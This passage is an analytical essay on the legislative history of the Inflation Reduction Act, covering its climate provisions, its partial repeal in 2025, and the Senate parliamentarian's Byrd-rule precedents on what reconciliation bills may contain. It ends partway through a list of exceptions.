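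The Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act on August 7, 2022, after nearly 16 hours of amendment votes. All 50 Democrats voted for it, all 50 Republicans voted against it, and Vice President Harris broke the tie. Under a rule printed in the Congressional Record's *Volume 168, Number 135* (2022), the House had three hours of debate and considered only whether to accept the Senate's text. The House accepted the text on August 12 by 220 to 207, again without a Republican vote, and Biden signed the law four days later.

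The bill came close to failing several times. For most of the seven months after Manchin's refusal in December, it had no majority and no agreed text. If Manchin had waited a few months for better inflation figures, as he suggested on July 14, the reconciliation instructions would have expired on September 30, and Democrats would have needed a new budget resolution in the weeks around an election in which they lost the House. Even in August, the death or serious illness of one Democratic senator could have defeated the bill.

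### What Manchin and Sinema obtained

Manchin's largest demand was for a smaller bill. The final law dropped the money for child care, preschool, home care and paid leave. It contained roughly $499 billion in new spending and tax breaks over ten years and raised or saved $738 billion, according to *CBO Scores IRA with $238 Billion of Deficit Reduction* from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a research group that campaigns for smaller deficits.

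Climate spending was cut much less than the rest of the bill. In the autumn of 2021, the White House had put it at $555 billion, about a quarter of the bill. The final figure was $391 billion, nearly four-fifths of a much smaller bill.

Manchin also won guarantees for oil and gas. For ten years, the Interior Department may issue offshore wind leases only if it has offered at least 60 million acres of seabed for oil and gas leasing in the preceding year. A similar rule covers wind and solar projects on federal land. Companies don't have to lease the acreage offered, however. The law also raised the minimum royalty on new onshore oil and gas leases from 12.5 percent to about 16.7 percent. Manchin opposed a bonus for electric cars built by union workers, and the final bill left it out. Schumer and other leaders also promised him a separate bill to speed up permits for energy projects.

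Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona cared more about taxes. House Democrats had hoped in 2021 to raise the corporate tax rate from 21 percent to 26.5 percent, but her opposition stopped them. Schumer and Manchin therefore relied on a 15 percent minimum tax on the profits that very large companies report to shareholders. They also proposed to tighten the "carried interest" rule, which lets investment fund managers pay a lower tax rate on much of their income.

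Sinema had not taken part in the secret talks, and Schumer had to bargain with her after announcing the agreement. He dropped the carried interest provision, worth $13 billion, and softened the minimum tax for manufacturers. The minimum tax would have raised $313 billion under the first text, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *What's In the Inflation Reduction Act?* (2022), and was expected to raise $222 billion under the final law. A new 1 percent tax on companies that buy back their own shares made up $74 billion of the difference. Sinema also obtained money for drought relief in western states.

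On the last day of Senate debate, Kyrsten Sinema and six other Democrats joined Republicans to protect businesses owned by private equity funds from the bill's corporate minimum tax. Democrats made up the revenue by extending an existing limit on deductions for business losses.

Sinema's changes mostly reduced the bill's deficit savings, which fell from $305 billion to $238 billion, while climate funding rose slightly, from $386 billion in the first text to $391 billion in the last.

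Senators on the left could also have blocked the bill, but they had less bargaining power than Manchin because they badly wanted a bill and he was willing to go without one. Bernie Sanders thought the bill much too small and offered amendments to expand it. Democrats who agreed with him voted them down because any addition might lose Manchin's vote.

### The climate provisions, sorted by instrument

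Matheson, in *Tax Credits in US Climate Deal Bring Paris Accords Goals Closer*, divides the official ten-year estimates by the kind of policy:

| Instrument | Estimated amount, 2022–2031 | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credits | $270 billion | Renewable and nuclear power, factories for clean energy equipment, buildings, electric vehicles, cleaner fuels |
| Grants, loans and other spending | About $117 billion | Conservation, rural electricity, cleaner industry, pollution reduction, home energy rebates |
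| Charges on fossil fuels | About $20 billion | Taxes on oil and coal, and the charge on methane emissions |

The government planned to give out about $19 to support cleaner energy and conservation for every dollar it expected to collect from fossil fuel companies through these charges.

A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill by a set amount for doing something Congress wants. The investment credit covers part of the cost of building a solar farm, for example, and the production credit pays a wind farm for each unit of electricity it generates. The Act let companies without enough taxable profit to use their credits sell them to other firms, and let public and nonprofit power producers collect the value in cash.

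Congress set no overall limit on most of these credits, so their cost depended on how many projects people built. Later estimates put the energy provisions at $660 billion through 2031, two-thirds more than the estimate at passage, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRA Energy Provisions Could Cost Two-Thirds More Than Originally Estimated*.

A company building a large solar farm for $100 million could claim a $30 million tax credit if it paid the prevailing local wage and employed enough registered apprentices, and $6 million if it didn't. It could earn up to $20 million more by using American-made materials and building in an area that had depended on fossil fuels. Because these were conditions on funding, a company could ignore the wage standard, but doing so on this project would cost it $24 million. A reconciliation bill could therefore include a labor standard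 with a large financial incentive, although the standard applied only to companies that wanted the full credit.

The Energy Department received authority to guarantee up to $250 billion in loans for rebuilding energy infrastructure, according to Ramseur's *Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 (IRA)* (2023). A guarantee costs the government money only if the borrower fails to repay, so the budget counts the expected losses and fees rather than the whole amount.

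### How the methane charge worked

Among the climate provisions, the methane charge came closest to a limit on emissions. Methane, the main component of natural gas, escapes from wells, pipelines and processing plants. Over a century, a ton of it warms the planet about 28 times as much as a ton of carbon dioxide. The charge was the first federal charge placed directly on greenhouse gas emissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2025).

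The methane charge applied to oil and gas facilities that reported emissions equivalent to at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. The House version of the bill would have covered more facilities by directing the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to lower the reporting threshold to 10,000 tons. Ramseur (2022) notes in *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* that the final law fixed the charge's threshold at 25,000 tons regardless of any later EPA action.

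The operator of a facility above the threshold owed money only for methane beyond an allowance, which the law set as a share of the gas the facility sent to market. The share was 0.2 percent for a production site, 0.11 percent for a transmission pipeline and 0.05 percent for most other facilities. The charge was $900 a ton for emissions in 2024, $1,200 for 2025 and $1,500 from 2026 on, equivalent to a carbon price that starts at $32 a ton and rises to $54.

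Suppose a production site has an allowance of 2,000 tons and emits 3,000. Its owner would owe $900,000 for the extra 1,000 tons at the 2024 rate and $1.5 million at the 2026 rate. But Jones Day's *Methane Charges* (2022), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that the charge depended only on total emissions across commonly owned facilities. If the owner also had a processing plant that emitted 1,000 tons less than its own allowance, the owner would owe nothing.

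The charge also did not cover local networks that deliver gas to homes, permanently shut and plugged wells, or emissions caused by certain delays in environmental permits. A facility was exempt if it complied with separate EPA methane regulations, once those were in force and at least as strict as a draft from November 2021.

Because of the allowances and exemptions, most of the industry would not pay the charge. Of the 2,112 facilities of the relevant types that reported methane emissions in 2022, the EPA estimated that 364 would pay. They would pay on about 20 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, a third of what all the facilities reported and 0.3 percent of total US emissions. The EPA expected the charge to raise about $525 million a year through 2027. The same law gave the industry $1.55 billion in grants to reduce its methane, equal to about three years of that revenue.

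The charge was still meant to change behavior. The EPA expected it to cut emissions by about 6 million tons a year through 2027, almost entirely because companies would find it cheaper to fix equipment than to pay. But the charge wasn't a binding limit, because a company that found repairs more expensive could keep emitting and pay.

The EPA's regulations set binding limits, which a party-line budget law probably could not have created. The EPA could issue them under the Clean Air Act, which Congress had passed decades earlier with votes from both parties. The Inflation Reduction Act supported the regulations by exempting facilities that complied with them from the charge, which gave companies a financial reason to want the regulations in force sooner.

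### The electricity program that Manchin stopped

In 2021 House Democrats had planned a more ambitious policy for power plants. Many climate advocates wanted a clean electricity standard, which requires utilities to get a rising share of their power from clean sources. Such a standard puts its costs on utilities and their customers and has almost no effect on the federal budget, so it would have violated the Byrd rule.

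Democrats rewrote the order as a system of payments called the Clean Electricity Performance Program. Utility Dive, a trade publication, described it as a clean energy standard modified to fit the rules of reconciliation.

Each utility would have had to raise its share of clean electricity by four percentage points a year from 2023 to 2030. The national share had been rising by about one point a year. A utility that met the target would have received $150 for each megawatt-hour of clean power it added beyond the first 1.5 points of increase. A utility that missed it would have paid $40 for each megawatt-hour it fell short, and would not have been allowed to pass that cost on to its customers. Lawson (2021) describes the program in *The Clean Electricity Performance Program (CEPP)*.

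A utility that sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year, half of them clean, would add 400,000 clean megawatt-hours if it reached 54 percent the next year. The first 150,000 would earn nothing, and the other 250,000 would earn $37.5 million. (The rules for the program's first year were slightly less generous.) If the utility reached only 53 percent, it would be 100,000 megawatt-hours short and owe $4 million. Most of the pressure on it would come from the prospect of losing the grant.

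Lawson notes that the program did not guarantee any reduction in emissions, because a utility could pay the penalty whenever that was cheaper than building clean power. *Reconciliation and the Clean Electricity Performance Program*, a critique from the American Action Forum, adds that utilities could defer payments to offset penalties against grants without making lasting changes. The program would also have cost taxpayers $150 billion over ten years, according to press reports.

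A House committee approved the energy title containing the program by 30 votes to 27 in September 2021, but in the Senate the energy committee, which Manchin chaired, had jurisdiction over the program. He argued that it made no sense to pay utilities for changes they were already making. He had a point about some of them, since state targets and voluntary goals of comparable ambition covered 69 percent of US electricity sales. But few of those policies would have met their targets by 2030, and the program's four points a year was about four times the recent national pace. The program would also have been especially hard on West Virginia, which got about 90 percent of its electricity from coal.

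By October 2021, Senator Joe Manchin's opposition appeared to have killed the program, according to RTO Insider's *Clean Electricity Performance Program (CEPP)*. Democrats dropped it for lack of one vote in their own party and kept the tax credits. The parliamentarian's advice never became decisive, so nobody knows whether the program would have survived the Byrd rule. It still shows how far drafters thought they could go in writing a regulation as a budget measure.

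### Why the bill passed

One version of this legislation failed in the Senate in December 2021, and another passed the same Senate in August 2022. Party control, the general form of the climate policy and the main lobbies hardly changed between the two attempts, so none of them alone explains why the second succeeded, though they may explain why an agreement was possible.

The most common explanation is that Democrats switched from trying to make fossil energy more expensive to paying people to build clean energy. Wind and solar companies, utilities and manufacturers stood to gain, while taxpayers in general bore the cost. The carbon cap would have raised costs for coal-state senators' own voters. The Act instead offered West Virginia extra credits for projects in coal communities and expanded the credit for capturing carbon dioxide from industrial plants.

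The best evidence for this explanation is what Manchin cut. He removed nearly all the new social programs, which mainly benefited parents and people who needed care, and left about 70 percent of the climate money, much of which would go to businesses. But he also chaired the energy committee and knew the subject, and he had complained that the social programs were priced as if they would soon expire, so the pattern fits the subsidy explanation but doesn't prove it. Subsidies also won no Republican votes, even from senators whose states stood to receive a lot of the money. They made the bill acceptable to Manchin, a Democrat who would have voted against a cap.

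Industry support mattered less than people sometimes claim. Companies that stood to receive credits lobbied for them, but the American Gas Association and other groups objected to the methane charge, and large companies disliked the minimum tax. Drug makers lost more, because the law let Medicare negotiate the prices of certain drugs, which they had bargained to prevent in 2009. The Congressional Budget Office expected these negotiations to save $96 billion over ten years. Drug makers fought the provision hard but failed to stop it. A party-line majority can therefore beat a rich and well-organized industry, at least on a measure that saves the government a lot of money.

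The bill needed the votes of all 50 Senate Democrats, which would have been harder to get in 2010. The party then held seats in North Dakota, Nebraska, Arkansas, Louisiana, Indiana and Missouri, as well as both seats in West Virginia. By 2022 it had lost all of these except Joe Manchin's. The polarization that eliminated Republican votes for climate policy had also removed most of the Democrats likely to oppose it, leaving a majority that was smaller but easier to unite.

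The coming midterm election pushed the 49 Senate Democrats other than Manchin to accept what they could get. They expected to lose at least one chamber, and most had little else to show for a year of negotiation. The election does less to explain Manchin's support, since he was not on the ballot until 2024 and the midterms were already approaching when he walked away from the talks on July 14.

Manchin and Schumer were able to settle a bill that changed much of the country's energy policy in nine days, from July 18 to July 27, because the House had already passed most of the climate text and congressional staff had spent more than a year refining it. Ramseur found that the methane charge was nearly identical to the House version, and the main credits for wind and solar power had existed for decades. Without this preparation, Manchin's change of mind nine weeks before the instructions expired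 might have come too late. But advocates had also spent years preparing the carbon cap, and it failed.

The biggest change between December and August was to the bill itself, which became much smaller, would now reduce the deficit, and protected oil and gas leasing. Manchin had objected to cost and inflation throughout, and the new version addressed both objections, at least on paper. These concessions are the most likely reason he agreed, though his sudden reversals in July are a reason not to be very confident about his motives. The subsidies and text prepared in advance also made the agreement possible. Democrats needed his vote because their majority had exactly 50 senators.

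### What the case refutes in the stall argument

Democrats used reconciliation to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, so they did not need 60 votes in the Senate. They still had no votes to spare there, because every Republican opposed the bill. The Act shows that one party can pass a major law on a polarized issue even when the other party is united against it.

The same Congress offers some evidence that a party-line fight on one subject need not ruin cooperation on others. The infrastructure law and the CHIPS and Science Act both passed with Republican votes while Democrats were pursuing reconciliation on and off. Reconciliation did strain that cooperation. McConnell threatened to block the CHIPS bill, and House Republican leaders urged their members to oppose it after Manchin and Schumer announced their agreement, but 24 House Republicans voted for it.

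But the Act's climate provisions did not prohibit any company from emitting greenhouse gases, so the stall argument still holds for laws that forbid or require conduct. Even Manchin, then the most powerful senator, could not get around the 60-vote threshold to change regulation. Schumer had promised him permitting reform, but it would have altered deadlines, reviews and court procedures, so Democrats left it out of the reconciliation bill. It received 47 votes when the Senate voted on it in December 2022.

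## What the Inflation Reduction Act achieved and what Congress repealed in 2025

Republicans won unified government in November 2024. In July 2025, less than three years after Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, they used reconciliation to repeal much of its climate program. Whether the Act still counts as a win depends on what it had achieved by then and how much of that survives the repeal.

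### What models expected the Act to do

*Emissions and Energy Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2023) compared results from nine independent models, six of the whole energy system and three of electricity alone. Each team projected US emissions with and without the Act.

The models projected that emissions in 2030 would be 33 to 40 percent below their 2005 level with the Act, with an average of 37 percent, and 25 to 31 percent below it without the Act, with an average of 28 percent. The Act therefore added about nine percentage points to the cut by 2030. The gap widened by 2035, when the projected cuts were 43 to 48 percent with the Act and 27 to 35 percent without it. No model projected that the United States would meet its pledge to cut emissions by at least 50 percent by 2030.

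On average, about two-thirds of the extra reduction in 2030 came from electricity. In the models, the country would add 58 gigawatts of wind and solar power a year through 2035 with the Act, compared with 27 without it. The annual record at the time was 33. (A gigawatt is roughly the capacity of one large nuclear reactor.)

Bistline and colleagues warn that these results are not predictions. The models only partly represented obstacles such as slow permits, scarce power lines and strained supply chains, which would make real emissions higher. They were also based on the law as written, with its main electricity credits lasting into the 2030s.

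### What people built, and how much of it the Act caused

In the two years after the Act passed, Americans invested 71 percent more in low-carbon technology than in the two years before, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments*. The *Clean Investment Monitor*, a database run by the research firm Rhodium Group and MIT, recorded $278 billion of investment in 2025, the most in any year since its records began in 2018. These figures include households' purchases of electric cars and heat pumps as well as solar farms and factories.

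It is much harder to say how much of this investment happened because of the Act. Federal credits for wind and solar power existed long before 2022, and the technology was already getting cheaper. Many states also require utilities to buy clean power. The country's stock of renewable power plants grew by 18.8 percent in the two years after the Act, slightly less than the 19.7 percent in the two years before. Growth might have been even slower without the credits, so this doesn't show that they failed.

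Balkir (2026), in *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, studied this question using the Act's bonus for areas that had depended on fossil fuels, which raised a solar farm's credit from 30 percent of its cost to 40 percent. An area could qualify if it had enough fossil fuel jobs and an unemployment rate at or above the national average. Balkir compared these areas with counties that had similar fossil fuel employment but lower unemployment, where projects got only the ordinary credit. The counties with the larger credit ended up with 33 percent more renewable capacity. But companies had planned many of those projects before the Act passed, and when Balkir accounted for them, the difference fell to 11 percent.

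So about two-thirds of the apparent effect came from projects that would probably have happened anyway. Balkir's study tests only the bonus, not the whole credit, so we can't apply that fraction to the entire Act. Some developers may also have moved projects from ordinary counties to ones with the bonus, which would make the bonus look more effective nationally than it was. Still, 11 percent is a real increase, and it appeared within about two years. The Act caused some of the boom, but the record totals overstate how much.

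### What the 2025 law ended and what it kept

The repeal was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which consisted mainly of tax cuts. The Senate passed it by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House accepted the Senate's text by 218 to 214. Trump signed it on July 4, 2025.

| Provision of the 2022 Act | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Credits for buying electric cars | Ended them on September 30, 2025 |
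| Credits for home solar panels and efficiency upgrades | Ended them on December 31, 2025 |
| Credits for wind and solar farms | Limited them to projects that start construction by July 4, 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 |
| Credits for hydrogen | Limited them to plants that start construction before 2028 |
| Credits for nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric power and for batteries | Kept them into the 2030s, with new limits on ties to China and some other countries |
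| Grants and loans | Canceled most of the money not yet committed |
| Charge on methane emissions | Postponed it to 2034 |

In March 2025, Congress had already struck down the EPA's rule for collecting the methane charge. The first payments, for 2024 emissions, were not yet due, so the EPA never collected any money from the charge.

The repeal fell mostly on the climate program. Medicare's drug price negotiations and the 15 percent corporate minimum tax both survived with limited changes.

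The deadlines for wind and solar power set off a rush to invest. Investment in clean electricity came to $105 billion in the four quarters from April 2025 to March 2026, 29 percent more than in the previous four, according to Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor* (2026) update. Electric car buyers also hurried to use their expiring credit, which helped make the third quarter of 2025 a record, but sales fell sharply after it ended. Total clean investment was $59 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 22 percent lower than a year earlier, in the latest figures from the *Clean Investment Monitor*. Companies also canceled more clean technology manufacturing investment in late 2025 than in any other quarter in eight years of records, according to RTO Insider's *Cleantech Manufacturing Investments Drop, Cancellations Rise*.

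### How much of the emissions cut remains

Rhodium Group has projected US emissions every year, so its forecasts from before and after the repeal can be roughly compared. In 2023 it projected that emissions would be 29 to 42 percent below the 2005 level in 2030 and 32 to 51 percent below it in 2035. Legal Planet's *Predictions of IRA's Success Solidify* (2023) took these figures as a sign that the Act was working. After the repeal, Rhodium Group lowered the 2035 range to between 26 and 35 percent. *Taking Stock 2026* (Kolus, King and colleagues, 2026) now projects 26 to 29 percent for 2030.

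That new range for 2030 falls inside the 25 to 31 percent that the nine models projected without the Act. The comparison probably overstates the loss by implying that nearly all of the Act's expected contribution by 2030 is gone. Data centers have pushed up electricity demand since 2023, so emissions without the Act would probably now be higher than those models projected. The 2026 projection also includes the effects of the Trump administration's ongoing repeal of pollution rules that were never part of the Act. Gaffney and King (2026) estimate in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* that actual emissions rose by 2.4 percent in 2025.

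*Glass Half Full* (Bermel, 2026) gives a more hopeful estimate. It models the power sector from 2025 to 2035 and compares current policy with a path on which the Act's credits and the Biden administration's power plant rules had both stayed in force. On average over those years, current policy preserves 74 percent of the new clean capacity and 67 percent of the emissions reduction expected on that path. Onshore wind does worst, keeping 47 percent of its expected new capacity, while large solar farms keep 80 percent.

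People could easily misread the 67 percent as the share of the Act's effect that survived. Bermel measures reductions from 2021, so her total includes cuts that cheaper technology and state policy would have produced anyway. Suppose power plants would have cut emissions by 30 units with no new federal policy, and by 60 with the Act and the Biden rules. If they now cut 40, they keep 67 percent of the whole reduction, but only 10 of the 30 units that federal policy had added. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

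Bermel notes that her current-policy scenario looks much like projections from before the Act, although those were based on different electricity demand. The credits that Congress kept barely change the outcome in her model, because she treats new nuclear and geothermal plants as too expensive to build before 2035. If those technologies get cheaper sooner, the surviving credits will be worth more. She attributes most of the lost emissions cuts to the repeal of the power plant rules, which would have forced coal plants to close, rather than to the loss of the credits. The gap widens over time, with power plant emissions 28 percent higher than on the old path in 2030 and 119 percent higher in 2035.

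No estimate isolates the effect of Congress's 2025 changes to the Act. Together, the available estimates suggest that most of the *additional* emissions cut people expected from the Act in 2022 has probably been lost, but much of the clean energy growth they associated with it will continue.

### Whether the Act built its own defenders

Many of the Act's architects expected new factories and solar farms to bring jobs to communities, including Republican ones, which would then resist repeal. Political scientists call this policy feedback. Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) described this strategy in *Public Opinion Foundations of the Clean Energy Transition* six months after the Act passed, but cautioned that the party-line vote could weaken confidence that the benefits would last, because voters tend to see laws that both parties support as more durable.

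Between the Act's passage and May 2025, companies announced $642 billion of clean energy investment in Republican congressional districts and $187 billion in Democratic ones, according to The New Republic. Eighteen House Republicans wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking him to keep some of the credits, though they supported ending others. Every signer who was still in Congress in 2025 voted for the repeal, the magazine reports. The bill passed the House so narrowly that two of them could have defeated it by switching their votes.

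Republicans had strong reasons not to vote against the bill. It contained most of Trump's domestic agenda, and a Republican who opposed it risked losing the next primary. Ending the credits also helped pay for the tax cuts, and the more companies relied on the credits, the more money Congress could save by ending them.

The defenders did win wind and solar developers more time to qualify for the tax credits. The House had voted to deny the credits to projects that did not start construction within 60 days of the bill becoming law. After several Republican senators, including Lisa Murkowski and Chuck Grassley, pressed for a longer deadline, the final law gave developers a year.

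Pressure from voters was weak, partly because most had heard little about the Act. In a spring 2025 survey by Yale's climate communication program, only 35 percent of voters had heard "a lot" or "some" about it. Even among voters who favored climate action, 47 percent had heard little or nothing.

For *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,026 adults in 2024 and measured how far each lived from a new solar farm, wind farm or clean energy factory. People who lived closest were six or seven percentage points more likely to have noticed a project than people in the same state who lived farthest away. They were no more likely to credit Biden for it, though the surveys were only large enough to rule out an effect above about seven points.

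Governors got more credit than Biden, by eight percentage points, and had done more to claim it. Gazmararian and colleagues collected public statements about 327 factory projects and found that governors had commented on more of them than the Biden administration had. Republican governors spoke about 59 percent of the projects in their states and never credited Biden. Companies thanked state and local officials most often. Even the administration mentioned the bipartisan infrastructure law more often than the Inflation Reduction Act, perhaps to keep projects in Republican areas out of party politics.

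Balkir found a more encouraging effect. After the Act passed, support for state renewable energy requirements rose by 5 points in the counties with larger credits, relative to similar counties, and by 10.5 points among moderate Republicans there. The two studies are compatible, because people can come to like wind farms without knowing which law helped pay for them. But this shift was local, and national support for expanding wind and solar power fell from 79 percent in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025, according to a Pew survey summarized in The Daily Climate's *Public support for renewable energy drops*.

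All this evidence comes from the Act's first years, when many factories were unfinished, and the program might have won more defenders if it had lasted longer. Unlike Social Security, which had decades to win defenders, the Act had less than three years, about as long as a party-line law can count on if the other party wins the next presidential election and both chambers of Congress.

### What lasts after a repeal

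One reading of this history is that a party-line win can be real but easy to undo. Republicans reversed much of the Act through the same procedure Democrats had used to pass it, also with a bare majority. Companies that had planned factories around ten years of credits lost part of their market. A law with votes from both parties might have given the next majority less reason to attack it.

The second reading compares the Act with what Congress would otherwise have passed. In July 2022, the alternative was the short bill without climate spending that Biden had urged the Senate to pass, and no bipartisan climate bill of similar size was close to passing. Compared with the short bill, the three years of added investment and the credits that Congress kept are gains, so the second reading seems stronger for this law.

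It is stronger partly because of the kind of policy the Act used. Most of the cost of a solar farm comes before it produces any electricity, and sunlight is free. Once a subsidy has helped build the farm, the owner earns more by running it than by closing it, whatever Congress does next. The 2025 law's cuts also applied mostly to new projects, so a wind farm already in service keeps earning its production credit for its first ten years.

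A subsidy has this advantage only after someone has spent the money. The EPA had moved about $20 billion of the Act's grants for local clean energy projects to accounts at Citibank before Trump took office. His administration had the bank freeze the accounts, so the money still in them could not fund any projects. It then tried to cancel the grants, and the recipients went to court.

A limit on an activity works only while people have to obey it. Climate Action Tracker reports that in September 2026 the EPA repealed the Biden administration's emissions standards for coal and gas power plants. In Bermel's model, those rules would have closed nearly all of the country's coal plants by 2035, and without them about 80 gigawatts of coal capacity remains. Some effects of a limit can outlast it, since a demolished plant will not reopen and a repaired pipeline valve stays repaired for a while. But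 as soon as a repeal takes effect, any company that still can is free to resume what the limit prohibited.

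## Rules the Senate has kept out of reconciliation bills

In early 2021 Senate Democrats tried to use the American Rescue Plan, a $1.9 trillion reconciliation bill for pandemic relief, to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15 over five years. This is the best-known test of whether a party can use reconciliation to regulate private business.

### The $15 minimum wage

Democrats had some reason to hope the higher wage would be allowed. The Byrd rule bars provisions whose budget effect is merely incidental to their policy effect, and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the higher wage would add $54 billion to federal deficits over ten years. Bernie Sanders, who then chaired the Senate Budget Committee, argued that so large an effect made the wage a budget matter. Some economists instead expected it to reduce deficits substantially, because better-paid workers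 pay more tax. One estimate put the extra income and payroll taxes at about $40 billion a year.

On February 25, 2021, the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that the provision would break the Byrd rule. She gave no reasons. For *The Senate's Shadow Doctrine*, Gould (2024) interviewed Senate staff who argue these cases before her office, and several pointed to how the money would have moved.

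A minimum wage law orders employers to pay their employees more. Apart from the pay of a small number of federal workers, it does not directly move money into or out of the Treasury. The budget changes only afterwards, as workers pay more tax and claim fewer benefits, and as some lose their jobs. The staff told Gould that the parliamentarian's office gives these secondary effects less weight, "even if the dollars are significant." If they counted in full, almost any regulation would qualify as a budget measure, since nearly all of them change what somebody earns or buys.

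The merely incidental test also compares a provision's budget effect with everything else it does, so even a large budget effect doesn't guarantee that it passes. The Congressional Budget Office expected affected workers to gain $333 billion in pay over the same ten years, after subtracting the wages of those who lost their jobs, which is about six times the effect on the deficit. One staff member told Gould that this imbalance between the effects on the private sector and the federal budget mattered to the decision.

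As a substitute, Democrats briefly considered taxing large companies that paid low wages. The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman proposed a fuller version, which would tax employers who paid less than a set wage and give the money to their workers. Gould thinks existing precedent would allow this, and suspects that nobody seriously tried it because senators dislike voting for new taxes. He cautions that if a tax meant to change behavior is so high that everyone avoids it, it raises little or no money, and the parliamentarian might then treat its budget effect as incidental too, though he found no real case of this.

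On March 5 Sanders offered the wage increase as an amendment anyway. He needed 60 votes to waive the Byrd rule and got 42. Eight members of the Democratic caucus joined all 50 Republicans in voting no. The amendment fell well short of a simple majority, so the parliamentarian's advice was not the only obstacle. However, some of the eight may have objected to the timing or the procedure rather than to a higher wage. The next day the Senate passed the relief bill without the increase.

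### Legal status for immigrants

Later in 2021 Democrats tried to use the Build Back Better Act to give permanent residence to about 8 million immigrants, including many whose parents had brought them to the country illegally as children. This seemed to have a stronger case for inclusion in a reconciliation bill than the minimum wage. The Congressional Budget Office expected it to add $140 billion to the deficit. Most of that effect was direct, because permanent residents can claim federal benefits that other immigrants can't. The plan also didn't force private people or companies to do anything.

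MacDonough advised against the proposal on September 19, and this time she explained why. Permanent residents can work in almost any job, sponsor relatives and live without fear of deportation, and none of these benefits has much to do with the federal budget. She called granting this status a "tremendous and enduring policy change that dwarfs its budgetary impact."

She also considered how a later majority could use the precedent. If 51 senators could grant legal status through reconciliation, 51 senators could also revoke it, including from people who had gained it by other means. Gould uses the term "symmetry" for the principle that whatever the parliamentarian lets one party do in a budget bill, the other party can undo in another.

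Democrats rewrote the plan twice. An old law lets people apply for residence if they have lived in the country since before 1972, and the first rewrite would have moved that date to 2010. MacDonough advised against that as well. The second offered temporary work permits and protection from deportation instead of permanent residence, and the House passed it in November. She advised against it on December 16, and three days later Joe Manchin ended the negotiations over the whole bill. Redrafting did not help because she objected to the plans' purpose, and each draft still changed the legal status of millions of people.

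### The insulin cap

The Inflation Reduction Act is a closer comparison, because Democrats wrote the same limit for a federal program and private companies. Their text capped what patients pay for insulin at $35 a month in both Medicare and private health insurance. MacDonough advised that only the Medicare cap could stay.

Medicare is a federal program, so the first cap changed the terms on which the government pays for a drug. The second limited how much of the cost private insurers could pass on to their customers. MacDonough made the same distinction that weekend about the bill's penalty for drug makers that raise prices faster than inflation. Democrats could apply it to drugs sold through Medicare but not to those sold through private insurance.

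Democrats left the private insulin cap, which was cheap and popular, in the bill and dared Republicans to object. Republicans objected, and on August 7, 2022 the Senate voted 57 to 43 to waive the Byrd rule, three votes short of the 60 needed. Seven Republicans joined all 50 Democrats in voting for the waiver. The Senate removed the private cap and passed the rest of the bill the same day, and the Medicare cap took effect in 2023.

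### The immigration enforcement bill of 2026

In May 2026 it was Republicans who wanted to pass a reconciliation bill, this one for $72 billion, most of it for Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Border Patrol. On May 14 MacDonough advised that several parts broke the Byrd rule, as The Fiscal Times' *Senate Parliamentarian Rules Against Parts of GOP Immigration Funding Bill* (2026) reported.

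Most of these sections spent money, which is normally the safest kind of provision. According to a statement from Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee, *Senate Parliamentarian Advises Byrd Rule Violations in Republicans’ ICE and Border Patrol*, the parliamentarian objected that the sections funding Customs and Border Protection would have paid for activities outside the jurisdiction of the committee that wrote them, which is one of the six grounds for removing a provision. Another section paid for screening children who arrive without a parent, in a way that weakened an anti-trafficking law. A third, worth $2.5 billion, also undermined a court settlement that protects detained migrant children.

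Two days later, the Senate parliamentarian advised against funding White House security connected with a ballroom Trump was building, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate parliamentarian deals setback to Trump’s ballroom security funding* (2026).

Republicans started rewriting the text at once. A person familiar with the advice told The Washington Times (2026) that the immigration sections needed only "very minor tweaks." After the advice on ballroom security money, a spokesman for John Thune, the Republican leader, described the plan as "Redraft. Refine. Resubmit" (The Fiscal Times, *Trump Ballroom Security Money Nixed by Senate Parliamentarian*, 2026).

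Redrafting of this kind often works for spending, because a committee can narrow what its money pays for and still spend it. In 2022 MacDonough advised against parts of the Inflation Reduction Act that gave the Environmental Protection Agency money to address "greenhouse gases" under the Clean Air Act. The Clean Air Act did not define the term, and Republicans argued that the new text would amend that law. Democrats added definitions that listed the gases covered by the new provisions, and she accepted the result. Sponsors of a minimum wage can't redraft their way around an objection to the order it gives employers, because that order is the policy itself.

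### The working pattern

These cases suggest that taxes, spending and conditions on new money tend to survive the Byrd rule, while commands to private parties tend not to. Gould reports that the parliamentarian's office strongly disfavors mandates on individuals and companies, though it has never published a rule to that effect.

The Inflation Reduction Act fits this well. Its methane charge survived, but Gould thinks a legal cap on methane emissions would not have. Its wage standard for companies claiming the full energy tax credit also survived, despite a Republican challenge. Within about eighteen months, the Senate had removed a general wage rule for employers from one bill and kept a wage condition for subsidized employers in another.

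A rule that requires or bans something does not qualify for a reconciliation bill just because it carries fines. In 1990 the Senate's presiding officer struck criminal penalties for breaking workplace safety rules from a reconciliation bill, ruling that the money they would raise was merely incidental.

The pattern works less well as a promise that anything involving money will pass. There are at least four kinds of exception:

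- **Tax changes with a large policy effect.** In 2017 Republicans tried to loosen a tax rule that stops churches and charities from campaigning for candidates. The change would have cost $2.1 billion over five years, but MacDonough advised that its policy effects outweighed that.
- **Fees.** In June 2025 she advised against several new charges on immigrants, including $1,000 to apply for asylum, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigrant Fees, Speedy Deportations Hit Senate Snag in GOP Bill* (2025). The final law charged $100. The larger fee may have looked more like a barrier than a source of revenue, but her reasons are not public.
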